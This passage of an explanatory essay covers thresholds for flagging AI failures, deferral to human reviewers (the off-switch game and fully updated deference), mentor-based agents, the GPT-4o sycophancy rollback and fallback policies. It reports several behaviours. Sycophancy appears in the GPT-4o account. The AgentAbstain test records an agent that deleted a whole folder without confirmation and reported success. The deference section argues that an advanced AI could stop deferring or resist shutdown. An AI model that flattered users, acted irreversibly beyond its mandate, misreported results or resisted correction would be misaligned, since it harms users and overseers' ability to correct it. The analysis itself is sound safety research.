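Suppose that when nothing is wrong, the gap between measures has a standard deviation of 1 for half of an assistant's users and 2 for the other half, perhaps because the smile detector reads their faces less reliably. A single threshold of 2.6 gives a false-alarm rate of 5% overall, but 0.5% in the first group and 10% in the second. Reviewers would spend most of their time on people whose faces the detector reads badly, and failures in the first group would have to be large to be flagged.

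Calibrating each group separately corrects this but requires more data. Conformal calibration at 5% needs at least 19 sound decisions from each group. With exactly 19, the threshold is the largest gap among them, which is a very unstable estimate. A few broad groups are therefore more practical than many narrow ones.

Positive and negative gaps can also justify separate thresholds, because flattery tends to produce a positive gap and useful but unwelcome advice a negative one. In the normal example, a trigger that ignores direction needs a threshold of 1.96 to keep its false-alarm rate at 5%, and it catches 71% of the failures. A trigger that fires only on positive gaps can use a threshold of 1.645 at the same false-alarm rate and catch 80%. The company would still want a trigger for negative gaps, with a high threshold, because advice can be needlessly harsh.

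### Guardrails at Airbnb and Spotify

Technology companies use a similar check when they test product changes. They choose guardrail metrics, which must not get worse while a team tries to improve another metric. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), the company built its system because a team could improve its own metrics at the expense of metrics that mattered to other teams. The system escalates a proposed change for review if a guardrail metric falls by more than a set threshold. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, it escalates any statistically significant fall, however small.

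The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers eventually stopped about five of them, so roughly 80% of the flagged changes went ahead. Those were not necessarily false alarms, since the affected teams may have accepted a real loss on one metric for a gain on another. If the only benefit of a review is stopping harmful changes, reviews at this rate are worthwhile when the harm prevented by each stopped change is more than five times the burden of a review. The article gives no figure for harmful changes that passed every guardrail, so the system's miss rate is unknown.

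Airbnb also requires each experiment to run until the standard error of its estimate is below a fraction of t, for instance 0.8t. At that limit, a change with no effect on a metric still has an 11% chance of appearing to lower it by more than t. With ten independent metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 67%. A true drop of exactly t sets off the alarm only half the time. A stricter limit would reduce both false alarms and missed drops, but the experiments would take longer. Those that reach few users would take longest, so Airbnb can give them a higher t.

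*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) treats false alarms as the main statistical problem with multiple guardrails, because a change must pass all of them and one mistaken failure blocks it. Spotify gives priority to avoiding missed declines, which would let it release something harmful. Its method requires a larger sample for each added guardrail to preserve the chance of detecting a real decline. The same trade-off applies to a disagreement trigger with many well-being measures, because each added measure is another opportunity for a false alarm.

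Spotify's guardrails are compulsory. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, describes changes that raise use of one feature while overall satisfaction falls, and others whose benefit disappears within weeks. The 42% is a share of all experiments and includes changes that merely failed to improve anything, so it is not comparable with Airbnb's 20%. A guardrail that fires on every experiment is too sensitive. Rydberg advises teams to decide the smallest decline that matters before they see any results, because otherwise they will find a way to explain each decline away.

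Harmful or useless changes are also far more common in these experiments than the 1% in the earlier example. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that only about 12% of experiments produce a clear improvement in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments. When failures are this common, the cost rule can justify checking every change.

### Thresholds after optimization

The main weakness of all these methods is that they set the threshold using past decisions, while an optimizer searches for new ones. Fannjiang and colleagues give the example of an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to design better ones. Because the engineer used the model to choose the new designs, its errors on them may relate to its errors on the measured proteins in ways the engineer doesn't know. They call this feedback covariate shift. It breaks the assumption behind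 ordinary conformal calibration that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

Even a mild search over candidate replies can make a carefully chosen threshold less effective. At a threshold of 1.645, the trigger in the earlier example misses 20 failures in 10,000 decisions. Suppose the system writes 100 candidate replies to each message and sends the one with the highest satisfaction score among those that don't set off the trigger. There is an 18% chance that at least one of the 100 is a failure the trigger misses. If the errors that cause failures also inflate the scores, the system will tend to send those replies, and the failure rate could rise from 0.2% towards 18%, even though the threshold and the trigger's behaviour on ordinary replies haven't changed.

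Choosing among whole versions of an assistant causes a similar bias. Prinster and colleagues point out that if a company estimates the risk of every candidate and adopts the most heavily optimized one that still looks safe, it favours candidates whose risk it has underestimated. In one of their experiments, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without risk control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints.

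Disagreement may also become less informative in unfamiliar situations. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied five models that predict how a simulated running animal moves. Near the situations in their training data, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their error. When the animal acted at random, the correlation was 0.03, so no threshold on disagreement would have separated good predictions from bad ones. But for two other families of models, disagreement still had correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 with error in tests that included unfamiliar situations.

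Recalibrating during training helps. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, shows that a calibrated guarantee weakens as new cases move further from the calibration data, and it recommends recalculating the thresholds at every checkpoint. The cases used for this must stay out of training, and Afrin and Shihab also keep them separate from the search and the final evaluation. The obstacle for well-being is the time recalibration takes. If a company needs reports from a month later to tell whether a decision was sound, ten recalibrations in sequence take ten months.

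Prinster and colleagues instead restrict the optimizer. Their method starts from an old policy with acceptable risk and limits the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking any action to the old policy's. It estimates the risk at each limit by reweighting past outcomes, then starts with the strictest limit and loosens it, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the target. In the sequence experiment, this kept the risk under control while the proposals continued to improve. Moderate limits led to slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee assumes that the kinds of requests people make stay the same. It also requires someone to have measured the harm in the past outcomes, so a company that judged harm by satisfaction clicks would control only the risk of users clicking that they were dissatisfied.

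## Handing the decision to a human

When the gap between measures passes the threshold, the system can defer to a person. The rule in the previous section represented that person by a single number, the probability that a review corrects a failure. The value of deferral also depends on how uncertain the system is, what the reviewer can see and how the question is presented.

### Why uncertainty makes deferral worthwhile

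Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study deferral as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure which actions do so. It is considering an action worth U to the human, and it has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to object. This is worth U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
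- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to advise someone to confront a friend. The advice is worth +10 by one well-being measure and −8 by another, and the assistant considers the two equally likely to be right. Giving the advice without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average, so an assistant that could not ask would go ahead. A perfect reviewer would allow the advice if it was worth +10 and block it if it was worth −8. That raises the average to 0.5 × 10 = 5, so asking the reviewer adds 4.

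Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that waiting is never worse than the robot's other options if the human always allows good actions and always stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The robot loses nothing by its own standard when it is stopped, because the human stops only actions that would have done harm.

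The benefit comes entirely from the link between the human's decision and the action's true value. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth only 0.5 in the example, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. In symbols, the gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U.

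Disagreement between measures gives the assistant reason to take both +10 and −8 seriously. When every measure is positive, the assistant has little reason to ask a human.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

A real reviewer sometimes blocks good advice or allows bad advice. If the probability of error is e for both good and bad advice, deferral in the example is worth 5 − 9e. This exceeds 1 when e is below 4/9, or about 44%, so even a poor reviewer is worth asking.

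Let A be the probability of the good outcome times 10, and B the probability of the bad outcome times 8. Deferral is worthwhile when e is less than min(A, B) / (A + B). This limit falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident.

| Probability that the advice is worth +10 | Best value without asking | Value with a perfect reviewer | Deferral pays if the reviewer errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
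| 20% | 0 (no advice) | 2 | 24% |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

These figures leave out the loss from carrying out the review. At 95% confidence, even a perfect reviewer is not worth consulting if that loss is more than 0.4.

Confidence is sometimes a good reason to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear task and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

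Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the action's true value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human's corrections were random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops two assumptions as unrealistic, that the robot's belief is normally distributed and that human error follows a particular model. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the shape of its beliefs or of the human's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as a game in which one player sends a signal and another acts on it. It describes the same danger, which is that a robot has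 less incentive to defer when it is too certain and considers the human irrational.

That danger is serious for a system that relies on well-being measures, because errors the measures share make it overconfident. Suppose flattery has inflated every measure, so the assistant is 95% confident that its action is worth +10 when the evidence justifies only 50%. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time, the assistant calculates that deferring would lower the expected value from 9.1 to 8.5, so it goes ahead. At the justified 50%, deferring would raise the expected value from 1 to 4.1.

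Making the system as uncertain as possible is not a solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait for a human but makes it less useful, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from MIRI to Stuart Russell's research group. MIRI is the organization of the AI safety writer Eliezer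 Yudkowsky, and Russell co-wrote the off-switch paper.

The same numbers can illustrate the objection. With a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, deferral is worth 4.1. Suppose the assistant could study past reviews and follow-up surveys until it judged such advice correctly 97% of the time. Deciding for itself would be worth 5 − 9 × 0.03 = 4.73, so by its own calculation it should stop deferring. An advanced system that foresaw this could also have a reason to resist being switched off today, since a shutdown would prevent it from learning and acting on what it learned.

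This matters because the system may learn the wrong thing. Its designers must specify in advance what counts as evidence about human good, and they may get this wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that tries to satisfy human preferences and concludes that it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, and people's answers could settle that, but they would not lead it to question the paperclips.

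*Problem of fully updated deference* considers several ways to keep such an AI deferring and argues that each fails:

- Designers could make the AI believe that watching people will teach it nothing more. But it defers only because it expects people's behaviour to track what is good, and behaviour that does so is evidence it can learn from.
- They could make it treat people's behaviour as ambiguous between the remaining possibilities. If people can do fairly well on all of those possibilities at once, though, a more capable AI can probably do better on all of them.
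- They could give it uncertainty that no observation can resolve. Once it has learned all it can, it will average over whatever remains and act on the average, just as the assistant with no reviewer acts for an expected value of 1.

One argument against handing over the decision is that an AI that has correctly learned what is good for people no longer needs to defer to them. *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts this, but adds that as of 2017 every formal proposal for such a learning rule had quickly met a decisive objection. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can write a rule good enough to make deference unnecessary. For well-being, the identification limit described earlier is a reason to doubt that they can. If all the evidence comes from measures that share an error, more of it will make a system more confident without correcting that error.

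Another possible reply is that today's assistants are far from full updating, because evidence about how people's lives turn out is sparse and slow to arrive. This is a good reason to expect deferral to stay useful for some time, but it offers little protection against a system that plans far ahead.

To defer for the right reason, an AI would have to expect its conclusions to be wrong even after accounting for that expectation. *Problem of fully updated deference* compares this with the puzzle Death in Damascus, in which a near-perfect predictor tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Some decision theories can represent the puzzle, but it is unclear whether any of them leads to reasoning that would make an AI accept shutdown.

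A company can avoid part of the problem by itself setting the rule for when the assistant defers. The assistant then has to hand over the decision whenever the gap between the measures exceeds the threshold, even if its own estimate favours going ahead.

### An agent that asks a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that starts with frequent help and gradually needs less. It learns from rewards, and it has a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step it does the following:

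1. It updates the weight of each world-model, which is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, according to how well that model has predicted events so far.
2. It takes the models with the highest weights until together they hold more than a share β of the total. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest, and calls that figure Y.
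4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward X that this mentor would get in that world.
5. It draws a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

In the following invented example, an adviser has two world-models and two policies. The entries are expected rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

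| World-model | Weight | Flattering advice | Plain advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks track well-being | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Clicks mislead | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.6, only the first model counts and the agent flatters, but if β is 0.95, both models count. The worst case is then 0.1 for flattery and 0.5 for plain advice, so the agent chooses plain advice and Y is 0.5. Suppose it then draws a mentor who would get 0.8. The agent asks the mentor for help when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time if Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the mentor would get only 0.4, the agent doesn't ask.

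Disagreement between the world-models therefore steers the agent away from the disputed action and, by lowering Y, makes the agent more likely to ask for help.

Cohen and Hutter prove three results, assuming that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models and that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. The probability that it asks for help shrinks to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before.

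The probability of breaking that last promise, over the agent's whole lifetime, is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the starting weight of one particular world-model. That model matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then its predictions are as good as the truth's, so evidence never counts against it. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set that the agent considers, and the worst case for causing the event is zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks. With w at 0.001, keeping the probability below 5% requires a β of 99.995%.

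Designers don't have to list the disasters in advance, which helps when they can't foresee every way to harm someone. But the guarantee covers only events that haven't happened before, so it doesn't cover flattery, which has happened many times.

Worse, Cohen and Hutter also show that if a mentor chooses heads or tails at random and heads gives more reward, the agent will eventually choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. By the same logic, if the reward is a satisfaction click and the mentor flatters people in half of all conversations, the agent will learn to flatter them in more than half. The method is also computationally feasible only with very simple models, and it guarantees performance only in the long run.

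### Why the agent cannot learn by trial alone

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that explore without a mentor, and do so enough to eventually behave optimally in any computable world. They show that, unless near-perfect reward forever is available, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become impossible for such an agent to bring about. The agent will therefore eventually be either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more.

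For an assistant, the irreversible events include a user cutting off a sibling or leaving a job. The assistant should not find out whether advice to do these things is harmful by trying it on people.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask how rarely an agent can consult a mentor and still be safe. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor. Its score is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in every round, which is much harder to keep high than the average probability per round. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

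Their first result is that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it every time. They also show that if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor over the whole period while the rate of questions falls to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to settings where actions permanently change what happens next.

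The positive result of 2024 depends on a condition called local generalization: using the mentor's answer for situation x′ in situation x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′. This seems reasonable for a robotic vehicle on two similar roads, but it may not hold for personal advice. Two people can describe the same quarrel in almost the same words but need different advice because one of them is afraid of their partner. The condition would hold only if the system's description of each situation captured that fear.

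*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor policy the first time a simple condition describing a catastrophe is met. The mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. The agent is not computable. It also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it. The paper's guarantee requires that the mentors never cause the catastrophe.

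### The reviewer as one more measure

All of these guarantees are relative to the mentor. A human reviewer's verdict is another well-being measure, with its own error and possibly some of the errors in the other measures. For example, a reviewer may like a warm, flattering conversation for the same reason the user did.

The break-even figure of 44% does not reflect this problem because it assumes that the reviewer errs equally often on good and bad advice. Suppose a reviewer allows 95% of good advice and 90% of bad advice. In the example with equal odds, deferral is then worth 4.75 − 3.6 = 1.15, barely more than the 1 the assistant gets by acting alone. If the reviewer allows 95% of good advice but only 20% of bad advice, the value rises to 3.95. Both reviewers block only 5% of good advice, so a company that looked only at complaints about blocked advice could not tell them apart.

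Reviewers therefore need information that the measures lack, such as what happened to the user's friendship afterwards. Changing the reviewers' task may also help. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have taken themselves. In their design, the mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's plan. A company could ask reviewers to write their own reply before they see the assistant's.

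Reviewer quality also determines how many reviews a company needs. Suppose a system is right in a share a of the cases it handles alone, reviewers are right in a share r, and the company sends a share s to reviewers. Overall reliability is

R = (1 − s)a + sr.

If a is 70% and the company wants 76%, it must send reviewers 30% of cases if they are right 90% of the time, or 60% if they are right 80% of the time. If the extra work makes reviewers less accurate, the company must send them even more cases.

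In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a test with 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the system had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule assigned the least confident verdicts to human review. The researchers assumed a success rate for these reviews rather than running them, and calculated how much review each system would need to reach each of 31 reliability targets.

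| Assumed success of human review | Average share of cases sent to review |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38.9% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 76.3% |

Lowering the assumed success rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the review burden by 23 percentage points. At 0.80, 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target required a human to review every case.

The share of cases needing review also depended on how well the signal used to select them identified errors. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC 0.68 against 0.60). To reach 76% reliability with reviewers assumed to be right 90% of the time, Sonnet 5 needed review for 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 for 39.2%. Disagreement between well-being measures would likewise waste reviewers' time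 if it were a weak signal of error.

Clinical audits at least have reference answers, but a company that reviews advice about friendships would have to estimate r from something like later reports, and could easily assume 0.90 when the true value was 0.80.

### Asking a useful question

A system can defer and still learn little if it asks the wrong question. The best question distinguishes between interpretations that fit past evidence well but can't be maximized together. *SafeCommit* (2026) illustrates this with an AI agent that must delete temporary files and send a completion note. The agent's memory suggests that both steps are safe, but the folder may now hold shared results, and the recipient's address may be out of date or planted by an attacker. Asking "are you sure?" may settle neither doubt. Checking who owns the folder and whether the recipient is authorized settles both. If the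 recipient stays in doubt, the agent can pass that decision to a person.

For candidate A in the first example, the question "Would you still give this advice if you had heard the friend's side?" addresses the reason the measures disagree. "Is this a good conversation?" would be a poor question because reviewers might well say yes.

Agents also sometimes fail to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions escalated from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation, and reported success. In another case, a $5 million transfer failed only because of insufficient funds. These failures are another reason to use a fixed trigger to determine when an agent defers to a human.

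A subtler problem is that a more capable system may be able to predict the answer to each question it could ask. Suppose an assistant tends to take the user's side in quarrels. "Should the assistant support people who feel hurt?" will probably get a yes, while "Should the assistant blame someone it has never heard from?" will probably get a no. If the system can foresee both answers, it can choose the answer by choosing the question, and the human only approves what the system has chosen. In the earlier example, deferring with a question that always gets a yes is worth exactly 1, the same as not asking.

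One proposed remedy is to give the system examples of questions that people have labelled manipulative or honest, and have it prefer honest ones. It could also ask for feedback on its own questions. But as the system becomes more capable, it may eventually find several questions that all count as honest but lead to different, predictable answers. It could also predict how people will label its questions, and so steer the labels. Human advice would then no longer constrain the system, and it would have to extend human values by its own judgement, ideally with extra caution.

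Some conflicts may also be impossible to explain to a person. When an image classifier can't choose between two interpretations, a developer can print some pictures and ask which is right. A future AI might have to choose between two abstract concepts that people have no words for, and nobody knows how to write code that turns that choice into a clear question. The AI could work out how to ask, but only if it was already motivated to find out what people want, and the safeguard was supposed to check that motivation, not rely on it.

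Conflicts are much easier to explain when the trigger is built from measures with plain meanings, such as clicks, smiles and follow-up surveys, than when it is built from a model's internal features. A reviewer can read the conversation and see, for example, that the user was pleased in March and lonely in April.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows what can happen when human judgement disagrees with the other measures and nobody has decided in advance how to respond. The account below comes mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the event.

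In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model's sycophancy included flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

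Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

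The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The good results were less independent than they looked. User ratings had helped to train the model, and OpenAI's user trials also relied on ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to please users was therefore likely to do well in those trials. The expert testers were the closest thing to a held-out measure. Their disagreement with the other results was the kind that a trigger should catch, but no rule required a particular response.

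The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the version, known internally as HH, won its trials because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritize engagement. OpenAI maintains that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the newspaper is right, the human warning was much clearer than OpenAI suggested. In both accounts, the people who had talked with the model had doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures.

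OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence comes from "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

In effect, human judgement can overrule the other measures when it disagrees with them, but OpenAI did not specify a threshold. "Slightly off" could describe almost any new model, and a company under pressure to launch can always decide that the feeling was not strong enough.

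That pressure seems to have continued. According to The Decoder, OpenAI added stricter safeguards to GPT-5 but brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o. The head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition that month, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitment, since a warmer model isn't necessarily sycophantic. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because they may never hear about a launch that testers blocked. OpenAI could make this easier by publishing how often testers object to a planned release and how often the release goes ahead anyway.

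## Fallback policies and stopping

OpenAI responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version, so users still had an assistant while the company investigated. A disagreement trigger can make this kind of switch automatically, which helps when no reviewer is free or a review would take too long. But someone has to choose the fallback policy in advance, and each common choice is safe only if the company already knows certain things.

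### Four fallbacks

| Fallback | What the system does | What the company must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | Runs the version that passed the latest review | That version was acceptable and still suits today's users |
| Ordinary human behaviour | Does what a typical person would do in its place | What people do in such situations, and that it is good enough |
| Worst-scoring measure | Picks the action whose lowest score is highest | The measures share a scale, cover what matters and are not too noisy |
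| Nothing | Withholds the action | Inaction does no serious harm here |

The last approved version is the easiest fallback to judge because it has a track record, but that record applies only to the people and conditions that produced it. If the company has since opened its service to teenagers, a version it approved for adults may not be safe for them.

Developers already use a weak form of imitation when they penalize a model for straying from its pretrained version, which learned to predict text that people wrote. Imitating people avoids strange behaviour but also copies their common faults. Friends often take each other's side in a quarrel, so an assistant that imitated them would often take the user's side.

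Doing nothing is usually harmless when the action is a film recommendation. It can be dangerous when a user has asked about chest pain.

### Choosing by the worst score

*Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* describes a continuum of ways to combine the scores for the parts of a plan. At the cautious end, the plan gets the minimum of its parts' scores, so one low score can rule it out. The average is in the middle, and the maximum is at the aggressive end. An action's scores s₁ to sⱼ on J well-being measures can be combined in the same ways.

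Two other rules fall between the minimum and the average. The smooth minimum is

−(1/k) ln[(1/J) Σᵢ exp(−k sᵢ)],

which approaches the minimum when k is large and the average when k is close to zero. The logarithmic rule adds up ln sᵢ, so it needs positive scores. Doubling any score adds the same amount, which means that raising a score from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 4 to 8.

The invented actions below have scores from 0 to 10 on two measures.

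| Scores | Average | Minimum | Smooth minimum, k = 1 | Smooth minimum, k = 0.5 | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 8 and 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |

The first two actions have the same average score. Every cautious rule ranks the lopsided first action last, because under these rules a high score on one measure does little to offset a low score on the other. The rules differ in how much weight they give to balance. The minimum ranks the third action highest, while the logarithmic rule favours an action with a somewhat lower worst score but a much higher best one.

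The main weakness of using the minimum reading is its sensitivity to noise. Suppose an action is truly worth +1 on every measure, and the system acts only if every reading is above zero. If each reading has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the system wrongly rejects the action 16% of the time with one measure, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

A single bad measure can be enough to block good actions. If four of the five measures are nearly exact and the fifth has an error with a standard deviation of 2, the system still rejects 31% of these good actions. For the person with paralyzed facial muscles described earlier, a smile detector gives every action the lowest score, so it would block them all. Smoothing helps little here, because the smooth minimum exceeds the lowest score by at most (ln J)/k.

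The minimum also fails to detect shared error. If flattery raises every measure, it raises the lowest one too.

A softer alternative reduces an action's score in proportion to the disagreement. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the average estimated value μ by a number that grows with two kinds of disagreement:

μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)].

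Here σₘ is the spread among several learned estimates of the action's value, and σₕ is the spread among annotators, whom Singha simulated. The constants λ, α and β set how much disagreement counts.

In a simulated grid with three traps that gave points but were not the intended goal, the agent visited the traps 93.6% less often than under a standard learning method. Average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.2. Singha attributes the lower reward to the avoided traps, which is largely right. But the remaining trap visits gave about 11 points per episode, at 4 points each, and reaching the goal would have added 10. The agent therefore probably seldom reached the goal, and much of its safety may have come from achieving very little.

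The formula is also unsuitable for negative scores, because disagreement makes a harmful action look better. If an action scores −4 and disagreement makes the divisor 4, the result is −1.

### When one goal is the better bet

Being cautious sometimes sacrifices benefit without gaining anything in return. Suppose a robot can move one square per turn along a row of three. There is a 50.1% chance that the left square is worth 1 per turn and a 49.9% chance that the right one is instead, and the robot can never find out which. Staying on the left is worth 0.501 per turn on average. Moving back and forth between the two ends is worth only 0.25, because the robot spends half its time in the middle. The best policy here is therefore to bet everything on the slightly more likely goal, even though that looks reckless.

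Several changes to the example would make a compromise better:

- A good compromise may exist. If another square paid 0.7 under the first goal and 0.5 under the second, staying there would be worth 0.6 on average.
- Returns may diminish. If each extra turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the best policy keeps going back to both.
- The true goal may have too little weight, or be missing from the list, because it is harder to specify than its rivals.
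- One goal may be much easier to score highly on, so it attracts most of the effort even if it is unlikely to be the right one.

All four are common with well-being. People can have both rest and friendship, and a tenth hour of either is usually worth less than the first. Satisfaction clicks are simpler to specify than a good life and easier to raise. Cautious rules are therefore a reasonable default for an assistant. But a choice between two job offers is closer to the robot's case, because the user can't take half of each.

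### What to stop

A company can stop an action, a deployment or further optimization. Stopping an action withholds one reply from one user. Stopping a deployment takes a version away from everyone who relies on it. Stopping further optimization leaves a model at its current or an earlier stage of training, so current users miss only improvements they don't yet have.

The alarm should determine which of these happens. A large gap between the measures on one reply is a reason to withhold that reply. If the gap widens throughout training, that is a reason to stop training, but it does not by itself justify switching off the version people already use.

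### Early stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for when to stop training, based on the geometry of rewards. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The list of these frequencies, η, is a point in a many-dimensional space. A reward function R is a list of the same length, and the policy's expected reward is η · R. R therefore acts as a direction, and a policy has a higher expected reward the further its point lies in that direction.

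The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy R₁ starts inside the solid and at first moves straight in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face and turns to follow the direction along it that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

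To use the rule, a developer must supply θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J₁(πᵢ₊₁) − J₁(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < ‖R₁‖ sin θ,

where J₁ is the expected proxy reward. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance in the next step. ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy, leaving out any part that makes no difference between policies.

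The sine comes from the largest angle the true reward could make with the next step. If that step makes an angle φ with the proxy, it gains ‖R₁‖ cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward could make an angle as large as φ + θ with the step, and it falls if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. This is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once a step gains less than half of what a step straight along the proxy would. At 60 degrees, the threshold is 87%.

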